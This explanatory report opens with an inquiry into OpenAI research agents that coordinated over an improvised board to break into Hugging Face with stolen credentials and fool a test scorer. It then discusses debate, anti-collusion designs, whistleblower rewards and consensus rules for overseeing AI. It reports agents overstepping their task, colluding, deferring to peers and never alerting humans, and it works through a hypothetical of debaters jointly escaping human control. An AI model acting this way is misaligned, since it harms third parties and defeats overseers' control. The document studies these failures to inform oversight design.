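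After one agent showed on 11 July that it had found a way in, the share of agents on the board that were taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started quickly joined, though some may have done so only briefly. The rate among all 1,200 agents was lower, at about 58 per cent, probably because many were not running when the attack was at its height.

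The 50 or so established members that did not join were not necessarily dissenters. A few agents on the board kept working on their own tasks, and others may have run out of time.

To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
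|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or infrastructure for the group | 66 |
| See what turned up | 44 |
| Carry out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Reset the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Help the other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined without an order from another agent. They wanted the same thing, and a reliable way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Unlike Anthropic's coding agents and sellers, they had little to fight over. They usually shared what they found without asking for anything in return, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any of them trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

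Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One agent acknowledged that it was out of scope but went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that wrote such a doubt in its private reasoning and then joined the attack without posting the doubt withheld dissent.

Training may have made the agents more willing to go along with their peers. OpenAI says that in a fraction of its training and evaluation runs, agents can delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. According to Anderson, the company believes this kind of training taught agents to defer to each other. Anderson also notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Its peers' example may only have given it an excuse to do what it was already inclined to do.

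It is hard to tell how much each factor contributed. A test like Hao and colleagues' could give agents the same opportunity to attack with and without messages from their peers. But Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

### The agents that objected

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It noticed that another agent was probably using a Hugging Face account to upload malicious files, judged this malicious and decided to stay away. The two agents could have agreed on every fact, so this was a dispute about values. The refusal had no visible effect on the attack, which went ahead with hundreds of other agents.

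Refusals are weak protection when a group is this large and needs only a few willing members. Suppose any one of 533 agents could start an attack, and each refuses 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all refuse is 0.99 to the power of 533, or about 0.5 per cent. For an even chance that nobody starts the attack, each agent would have to refuse about 99.87 per cent of the time. The odds would be better if the agents were similar enough to tend to refuse together.

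The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because few agents can find a way into a well-defended company. Two agents made the main breakthroughs in July. If both had refused, their refusals would have mattered far more than those of hundreds of followers, although another agent might have made the same discoveries later.

A second agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using. It decided that doing so was outside its task and ethically too risky, and as far as Wijk and colleagues know, it never used the key that way. Its objection probably prevented some damage, but it stayed in the coalition and kept using stolen credentials and exploring the company's systems.

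In another case, the group gave up a plan. An agent wanted to e-mail the owner of a private dataset and politely ask for access. It worried that this might be *social engineering*, manipulating people into giving access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent, 38148C, vetoed the e-mail for that reason, and the first agent obeyed. 38148C was apparently the same agent that had found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. It seems to have considered manipulating a stranger worse than breaking into a company's computers.

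This veto worked because the agent proposing the e-mail had asked for permission and accepted a single objection as final. The group also lost little by giving up the e-mail, since it had other ways to look for the data. Wijk and colleagues do not describe any agent asking for similar consent to the attack as a whole.

No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people or reporting the activity outside the group. Some thought this wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some treated the board as the proper authority. One of these found a private key in a log and posted a call for urgent containment, so its appeal went to the same agents that had probably exposed the key. Rewards for reporting might have given agents a motive to contact a human, but the agents would also have needed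 someone to contact.

### Holds, vetoes and owners

The agents had no formal way to decide what the group should do, but they invented rules for working together. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something unchanged, or VETO to block a proposed step. A shared file or project could have an *owner*, the only agent allowed to change it. Between 7 and 13 July, the agents posted about 3,800 messages that mainly coordinated work, including claims, plans, confirmations, holds and vetoes. They posted about ten times as many to share information or ideas.

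Sometimes the rules worked well. In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner, B, did not respond. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to restore it and asked itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D looked at how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one objected. When B came back, it thanked D and agreed to leave the file alone.

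Another agent used the same procedure far less carefully. It posted a higher-stakes proposal and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, but it allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Nobody replied, and it went ahead.

Such a short wait reveals little about what the others think. Suppose an agent that opposes the plan checks the board once every ten minutes, at a random moment. Its chance of seeing the proposal within 40 seconds is 40 in 600, or about 7 per cent. With ten such agents, the chance that at least one sees it in time is still only about 50 per cent. A countdown is a fair test of consent only if it gives members enough time to read the proposal and reply. Otherwise, the agent that sets the deadline can make sure that nobody objects.

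Some agents broke the rules or followed them inconsistently. One agent had asked others to wait before changing a shared store of code, then found that someone had changed it anyway, which meant its planned job would run the wrong program. It suspected that whoever did it was reckless or hostile, and planned to undo the change and post a veto. Like Anthropic's coding agents, it treated interference as a possible attack, but these agents already had a place to resolve the dispute.

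By 13 July, the agents also had trouble telling who was speaking. One accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Several agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, and 19 agents had posted keys by the end of that day. The signatures let agents check who had ordered a hold or a veto, though at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

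In some disputes, an agent's own interest conflicted with the group's. Organisers recruited agents for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might teach the others something about the scorer. One recruit, KAM1196A, promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds, and urged it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A's reasoning suggests it gave in, although the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment. In another case, an agent that had proposed a similar experiment abandoned its own attempt minutes before handing in its answer because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

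These agents disagreed about who should bear the consequences of cheating, who could change a file and whose order counted, but they took the group's aim for granted. Settling these disputes made the group better at pursuing that aim, so holds and vetoes probably helped the attack more often than they restrained it.

### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. All eleven agents that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They suspect an outside process ended the runs, since the agents had not discussed any deadline at which so many of them would run out of resources.

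One leading organiser also seems to have lost interest in the attack, though it still wanted to fool the scorer. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the programs in the test, but the agents it assigned to look for a connection found none.

Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them assumed the loss of access was a temporary fault and decided to wait. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke their credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

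The coalition survived the loss of its coordinators. On 13 July, the agents still running turned back to OpenAI's systems, and another agent took on an important coordinating role. The group had also recovered after OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, when it replaced the software that the agents had been misusing. Two days later, new agents created two more boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first.

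People had missed an earlier chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

### Limits of the inquiry and OpenAI's account

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises over three visits, answered seven agreed questions and looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI traces the origins of the breach to 7 May, when it was testing an unreleased model. The agents also kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The inquiry's figures would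 therefore not include an agent that objected in May or alerted someone in late July.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although about 5 per cent of the attackers ran on it too. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Its analysis could make the agents seem more scrupulous than they were, but it could also have missed real objections. The finding that agents often knew they were doing something unintended comes from a search of only 10 to 30 transcripts, whereas the search for agents that considered alerting humans covered all the transcripts.

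The transcripts also came only from agents that had used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6 per cent of them. Most of the others may never have come across the board, so the inquiry can't show how many would have refused to join. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model with similar tasks, so their 700 decisions to join are much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be.

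Critics argue that an inquiry is not independent if the company under investigation chooses the dates and questions, can remove material and decides whether to invite the investigators back. Some also object that the investigators had too little access to the earlier period, when agents began to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes. OpenAI also gave them a much fuller set of transcripts after they reported gaps in the first set.

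These criticisms mostly weaken explanations of why the agents cooperated. They cast less doubt on the finding that most established members joined the attack, because the final set of transcripts covered over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The language model would have had to misread many transcripts for that finding to be wrong.

OpenAI accepts part of the blame. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the company's findings, reports that the company described the breach as much as a failure of alignment, meaning that its agents did not act as people intended, as a failure of security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not check that claim, but they think the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents'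 actions.

OpenAI also plans to monitor its agents' reasoning more closely. In July, agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, but their doubts rarely restrained them. If a monitor had passed those doubts to a person in time, that person might have stopped the attack, even though the agents never asked for help.

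## Rewarding AI systems for contradicting each other

The agents that attacked Hugging Face argued about files, deadlines and an e-mail, but none of them stood to gain by exposing the attack. Some researchers want to build groups in which at least one member always has something to gain by contradicting the others. They propose making the systems compete before a judge, giving them separate tasks and information, or rewarding any member that reports collusion.

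### A debate before a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a person, whose verdict decides their reward. These systems compete, unlike the language models in earlier sections, which mostly discussed a question to find the right answer together.

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
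2. Each states an answer, and both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most useful true information.

The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. If Alice makes a mistake, Bob gains by pointing it out. Developers would run many debates during training. Afterwards, the system could answer questions without a debate each time.

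Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows only the line of argument that the debaters think the answer depends on, instead of covering every beach and every temperature, so it can stay short even if the full set of arguments is enormous.

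The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Counting prime numbers shows how that could be true. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to her total. Because the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds only one number remains. Alice loses because the judge can show she is wrong by checking some addition and testing whether that one number is prime.

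Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require, to generalise the example. A judge working alone can settle only problems it can solve quickly. With one adviser, it can also settle problems whose answers it can check quickly. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. ("Quickly" and "moderate" mean the time or memory grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.) Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges are people.

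Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits and a simple program as judge. The program named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when given six random pixels of a picture. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. That fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance.

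The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake any, which is a big advantage for honesty. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised two questions that the experiment left open: whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters that are better than they are at persuasion and deception. According to *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), the original proposal also mentioned that the game was zero-sum but did not formally analyse it.

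### Arguments too complex to check

Irving and colleagues themselves worried about how a judge would follow a debate over a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters might narrow their dispute to one step, but the judge might not know the terms in it. The judge might still be able to check whether the step follows logically, but it is uncertain whether people are good at checking statements they don't understand.

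The problem is worse when the honest debater can't find the flaw either. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two secret primes. She divides the numbers up to its square root into four intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows one of her four statements is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factor, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find it. Bob has to guess which interval to challenge, and if he guesses wrong, he is disputing a true statement. Even with only ten rounds of splitting, he would guess right every time in about one debate in a million.

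This is the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it also emerged in earlier experiments without anyone planning it. In their solution, Bob no longer has to find the flaw and only has to estimate how likely each statement is to be true.

Bob first gives a probability for Alice's overall claim, and the higher it is, the more reward she earns. She then breaks the claim into parts, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice picks a part and says whether his figure is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question a person can judge. At each stage, Alice earns a reward equal to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses that amount if she didn't.

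In the secret factor example, Bob can give the overall claim a probability near zero and each interval a 75 per cent chance of containing no factor. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is, she might pick an interval at random and say that 75 per cent is too low. She is right three times in four and gains 0.25; otherwise she loses 0.75. Her average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, so she no longer gains by confusing Bob.

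Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing effort comparable to Alice's, can always find probabilities that she can't beat by much on average. But the bound on his effort includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to split her argument into only a few parts at a time.

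An honest Alice is also worse off, because Bob can now defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its parts. The proof's guarantee holds for her only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that if each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing. A lower *ρ* means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion needs every one of 20 parts to be true, *ρ* is 20.

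Alice may be unable to find a stable argument for some correct claims, and the protocol then rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. On the grid, though, rejecting a correct but unstable argument for shutting off the northern district would leave the lines overloaded.

Even when an honest Alice's argument is stable, the proof guarantees her only an average reward of 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ after *d* levels of splitting, which is 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 3. A reward that small could be a weak signal to learn from. The theory is also still changing. A July 2026 revision corrected a flaw in the definition of stability that had caused an error in the main theorem.

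### Whether debate helps real judges

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer before the judge. In an influential early study by Khan and colleagues (2024), judges answered questions about a passage they could not read. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the advantage weakened when judges could read the passage too, so the debaters may have helped mainly by passing on evidence. The comparison may also have been unfair to consultancy because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, experiments of this kind made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

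Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoided both problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model attempted 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles and defended its solutions. In debate, a critic running on the same model could agree or disagree with each solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. This judge could see the whole task, and neither debater had to argue for something it judged false.

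The researchers scored judges with *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution itself instead of just summarising what it had heard.

| Debaters and judge | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
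|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. A simpler prompt halved the gain in the top row to 7.3 points. In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings.

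Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A company could therefore get most of the gain by asking for one independent criticism. But the experiment used debate only to judge answers and did not train models on the verdicts, so it can't show whether rewarding models for contradicting each other makes them more honest, as Irving and colleagues hoped.

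People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while weaker language models had mixed results, including some declines. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the *p*-value for that rise is 1.0, so it isn't evidence of an effect.

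### Drexler's case that varied systems need not unite

All of this assumes that Alice and Bob really compete. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. They also worried that a debater might hack the system so that both win forever.

The engineer Eric Drexler disputes the common view that several highly capable systems would always join forces against their users. He makes this argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of his report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He considers systems that answer questions, some far more capable than people, and allows that any of them might try to deceive its users.

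His first premise is that some circumstances make collusion difficult. Collusion is harder in a large group, especially if one defector can ruin the plan. It is also harder if members have different histories and opposed objectives, can communicate only through a few channels, and know little about each other's situation. It is harder still if each decision stands alone, because repeated dealings let members reward loyalty and punish betrayal, as the price-fixing sellers did.

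The second premise is that engineers can create these circumstances, often for ordinary reasons. They might have several different systems propose answers, because that produces better answers, and have others look for mistakes. They can also give each system only the information its task requires, and use fixed models that answer each question without remembering earlier ones.

Drexler argues that even a system with dangerous goals would correctly see collusion as risky in such a group. The group could be more trustworthy than any of its members, and people could use its answers to work on AI safety. *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), from King's College London, describes a broader version of this idea, in which an ecosystem of varied AI systems corrects its members' faults.

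Suppose nine critics each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a deceptive answer. If they act independently, all nine fail to expose it in only 4 per cent of cases (0.7 to the power of 9). If they are copies that always act alike, that rises to 70 per cent. Drexler accepts that copies might collude, and would often count several copies as a single source. Using different models may not make the critics independent, because even models from different companies share many errors. Those shared errors make it more likely that all nine critics miss the same deception, even if their goals differ.

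The attack on Hugging Face happened in nearly the opposite circumstances, among agents that were mostly copies and could exchange messages freely. That fits Drexler's first premise but is less encouraging for the second, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

### Cooperation without messages and interests outside the game

Critics reply that highly capable systems may be able to cooperate without communicating. Each could work out how the others think and decide to cooperate with those it expects to do the same. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives one reason to expect this. As reasoners improve, their individual biases shrink and they become more alike, because a given goal and situation call for the same action. The essay describes this as plausible but not necessary to the case for an alliance.

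A simpler reason for an alliance is that players in a game designed to be zero-sum can share interests outside it. Suppose winning a debate is worth 1 and losing −1, so evenly matched debaters expect 0. Alice suggests that they escape human control together. Success would be worth 10 to each, and failure −2.

| Chance that the escape succeeds | Value to Bob of joining | Value to Bob of exposing Alice |
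|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 1 |

Bob does better to expose Alice and win the debate at 20 per cent, but to join her at 40 per cent. The reward for contradiction therefore has to outweigh what the systems could gain by working together, which may grow as they become more capable. Two systems with exactly opposite goals would gain nothing by working together, but critics doubt that anyone can train goals so precisely.

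Drexler answers that his opponents claim collusion is inevitable, so they need to show that it would happen in every possible arrangement, not just in one. He also thinks systems could see that the others differ from them, which would give them reason to doubt that the others will cooperate. And a system that performs bounded tasks may have no ambitions in the outside world that a partner could appeal to.

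Drexler is right that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable. But even if some safe arrangement exists, engineers need to know which one it is and whether their own group meets its conditions. Size and variety matter here. Some people who accept his argument for large, carefully designed groups still expect two unrestricted debaters to collude once they are capable enough.

### Paying a member to report

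An authority could also raise the reward for betraying the group. Suppose three price-fixing sellers share a profit of 30 per round, 10 each. With a discount factor of 0.9, each expects 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 from continuing, compared with 30 from undercutting the others once. If a seller that undercuts can also report the group for a reward *R*, it gets 30 + *R*, which is more than 100 when *R* is above 70.

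That figure moves a great deal when the circumstances change. Each row below changes one thing.

| Circumstances | Reward must be above |
|---|---|
| As described | 70 |
| The others retaliate, at a cost of 20 to the reporter | 90 |
| The reporter sees only an even chance of payment | 140 |
| The payment comes five rounds later | 119 |
| The discount factor is 0.99 | 970 |
| Each round, there is a 10 per cent chance that another member reports first | 23 |

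Very patient members need a large reward to report the others, because they have so much future profit to lose. Suspicion lowers the reward needed. If another member may report at any time, the deal is worth only 10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 53, so a much smaller reward will end it. An authority that rewards only the first reporter gives every member a reason to worry that another will report first.

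Weak retaliation also has a drawback. If the sellers forgive a betrayal after three rounds of competition and then resume price-fixing, the reporter can still expect 0.9⁴ × 100, or about 66, from the renewed deal. A reward of 5 is then enough to induce a report, but the sellers could take turns reporting and collect the rewards as income. Paying each reward out of fines on the other members would prevent this, because the group as a whole would gain nothing.

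Rewards also tempt members of innocent groups to lie. Suppose the reward is 100, and the authority accepts 80 per cent of true reports and 10 per cent of false ones. A false report then earns 10 on average. With a penalty of 15 for every rejected report, a false report loses 3.5 on average, while a true one still earns 77, more than the 70 needed to make betrayal worthwhile. But the scheme depends on telling true reports from false ones, and a reporter can prove little when sellers match prices without communicating.

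Competition authorities already use *leniency*, which reduces or cancels the fine for a company that reports its own cartel. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) compared leniency with rewards in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, where people played a pricing game over many rounds without knowing when it would end. With fines alone, fewer cartels formed, but those that did charged more. This was because members used reporting, which was meant to break up cartels, to punish anyone who cheated on the agreement, even though they were fined too.

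Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. With rewards for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level. In an earlier version of the study, Spagnolo, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009) found that players systematically reported their cartels when rewarded for it. Denying leniency to ringleaders did not change how many cartels formed, but it raised prices.

Other experiments on leniency had mixed results. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) found that it made cartels less likely to survive. In Dijkstra and Haan's experiment, where players could talk freely, it only delayed cartels. Players used the conversations to build trust and settle disputes, and they seldom reported each other. Communication was so effective that prices stayed the same even after the authority had fined a cartel and the cartel no longer existed.

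That last result matters most for AI agents that have a private channel, as some of Anthropic's sellers did. An authority might have to limit the agents' communication as well as pay for reports.

The players in these experiments were people, and it is less clear what would reward an AI agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cared about their test scores, so a higher score for reporting might have led some of them to report. But those agents were badly mistaken about how OpenAI scored them, so they might also have doubted that a promised reward would come. An agent that saw only a 50% chance of receiving the reward would need to be promised twice as much.

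## Asking a human when members disagree

Rewards for reporting work only if a member chooses to claim one. A company can also have its software stop the council or call in a human whenever members disagree in an ordinary vote. This doesn't help when they all make the same mistake, and it can delay an urgent decision.

### How many approvals to require

Suppose three checkers each judge whether a proposed action is safe. Each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whether the action is safe or dangerous, and their errors are independent. If all three must approve, a dangerous action goes ahead only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But a safe action goes ahead only when all three are right, which happens 72.9 per cent of the time, so the rule blocks 27.1 per cent of safe actions. Under majority rule, approving a dangerous action or blocking a safe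 one takes at least two wrong votes, so each mistake happens 2.8 per cent of the time.

The last two columns of the table assume that half the time the checkers share a single judgement, so they are either all correct or all wrong.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous action passes | Safe action blocked | Dangerous action passes, shared errors | Safe action blocked, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
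| Three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% | 18.6% |
| Two | 2.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| One | 27.1% | 0.1% | 18.6% | 5.1% |

Shared errors remove most of the protection that unanimity offers. A dangerous action now passes about fifty times as often as it would if the checkers' errors were independent. Even if the checkers shared a judgement only one time in ten, it would pass about eleven times as often.

When dangerous actions are rare, unanimity also blocks many safe actions for each additional dangerous one it stops. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous and the checkers' errors are independent. Compared with majority rule, unanimity stops about three more dangerous actions and blocks about 2,400 more safe ones. It is worth using only if letting a dangerous action through does roughly 900 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That may be true of deleting a hospital's records,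 but not of sending a routine e-mail.

Both majority and unanimity rules are in use with language models. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that a majority of three models caught more posts that broke a platform's rules than single models did, and raised fewer false alarms. A majority of independent checkers should reduce both kinds of error. *EARS* (2026) required unanimity among judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to keep wrong labels very rare in the training examples it selected. It notes that developers can require fewer judges to agree if they want to send more cases to a human.

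### When doing nothing is dangerous

Now suppose the proposed action is to shut off the northern district, and the lines really are overloaded. With the same independent checkers, a council that needs three votes fails to act 27.1 per cent of the time, and the overload spreads. A council that needs only one vote fails to act just 0.1 per cent of the time, but it also shuts off the district in 27.1 per cent of false alarms.

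Unanimity therefore protects whatever happens by default, which is cautious only if that default is reasonably safe. The company should require it only for departing from such a default. If a needless blackout and a missed overload are about equally likely and equally harmful, majority rule does better than either extreme.

The council could also act when all three members approve, refuse when all three object, and otherwise ask a human. If their errors were independent, it would refer about 27 per cent of proposed actions to the human and decide only 0.1 per cent wrongly on its own. This seems to combine the advantages of both rules, provided that someone can answer all those questions well and in time.

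### Giving each action its lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies a similar rule inside a single system that learns to imitate a particular person. The system starts with a weighted list of models of how the person behaves. Whenever the person acts, models that gave the action a high probability gain weight. The system then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it, and with the remaining probability, it asks the person.

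| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second model | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Third model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lowest probability | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Here the system takes action A 20 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, and asks the person to choose in the remaining 70 per cent. If all three models had given each action a probability of 0.5, it would never have asked, because the lowest probabilities would have added up to 1. The system therefore asks because the models disagree, not because they are all uncertain in the same way.

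A setting called *α* determines which models count as leading. The system ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least *α* times the combined weight of itself and every model above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an *α* of 0.2 keeps the top two, because the third has only 0.1 of the total weight. An *α* of 0.05 keeps all three. A smaller *α* is safer but means the system asks the human more often.

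If the correct model is among the leading ones, the system never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would, so it never takes an action that the person would never take. Actions the person would rarely take can still become somewhat more likely, because the person may also choose them when asked. For example, if the third model is correct, the total probability of action A is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34, compared with 0.2 if the person always chose. The probability can at most double in one step, but these increases could build up over many steps if the system kept asking often.

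### What Cohen and colleagues prove

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero, and that the correct model stays among the leading ones for ever with probability at least 1 − *α*/*w*, where *w* is that model's starting weight. If *w* is 0.01 and *α* is 0.0001, that is 99 per cent. As long as the correct model stays there, any event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the system in charge, although this guarantee weakens over longer periods. Unlike earlier theory, the result doesn't assume that the learner can restart after a mistake, which matters for systems like a power grid.

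The results depend on the correct model being on the list from the start. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, since no computer model will match a person exactly. Developers also have to set *α* well below *w* without knowing *w*. The guarantee about unlikely events holds only if the world responds to an action the same way whether the person or the system took it. The system also imitates the person's bad habits.

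The most practical objection is that the system might ask too many questions. In a simulation, the system learned from a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, starting with about half a million models of her behaviour. It asked her for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. A client wanted a recommendation in only about three-eighths of the steps, so the system asked for help with roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations.

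What has been proved is far weaker, only a limit on the expected sum, over all steps, of the cube of the probability of asking. If the half-million models start with equal weights, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful over a travel agent's working life. Even a small limit would allow endless questions. For example, if the chance of asking at step *t* were 1/√*t*, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the system would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop asking.

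Cohen and colleagues call the worst-case growth in this limit a weakness and don't know whether a better proof exists. They suggest letting the system watch the person for a while first. That would help if most of the wrong models soon made bad predictions, but not if they differed from the correct one only in rare situations. A grid emergency is one such situation, so the system might still have many questions when the engineer has the least time to answer them.

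### Giving no answer when models disagree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related rule for dangers that nobody can see in the output, such as a secret message hidden in a picture. The rule assumes that at least *s* of the models in a group are safe, but doesn't require knowing which. The software draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model gives this answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it has accepted nothing after *R* attempts, it gives no answer.

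With *s* and *R* both set to 1, the three models in the table again produce action A 20 per cent of the time, action B 10 per cent and no answer 70 per cent. Allowing three attempts (*R* = 3) reduces the chance of no answer to 34 per cent. But it also triples the proven limit on the risk of an unsafe answer, which is *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models.

A hostile model that hides a message in a picture gives that exact picture a far higher probability than the other models do, so the rule will probably reject the picture. The rule will also reject an excellent answer that only one model is likely to give. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because that model might be hostile. A greater difficulty is that even harmless models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same long answer. And if *s* is 1, a single hostile model can block every answer.

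*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the method too often gives no answer, and proposes a version that always returns one, choosing among the rejected candidates if every attempt fails. Its proof treats the chance of every attempt failing as negligible. For the three models above, with two assumed safe and three attempts allowed, that chance is 4.3 per cent. Forcing an answer also removes the option to stop, which was the main benefit of noticing the disagreement. A grid company could instead call an engineer when every attempt fails.

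### Doubt within a single agent

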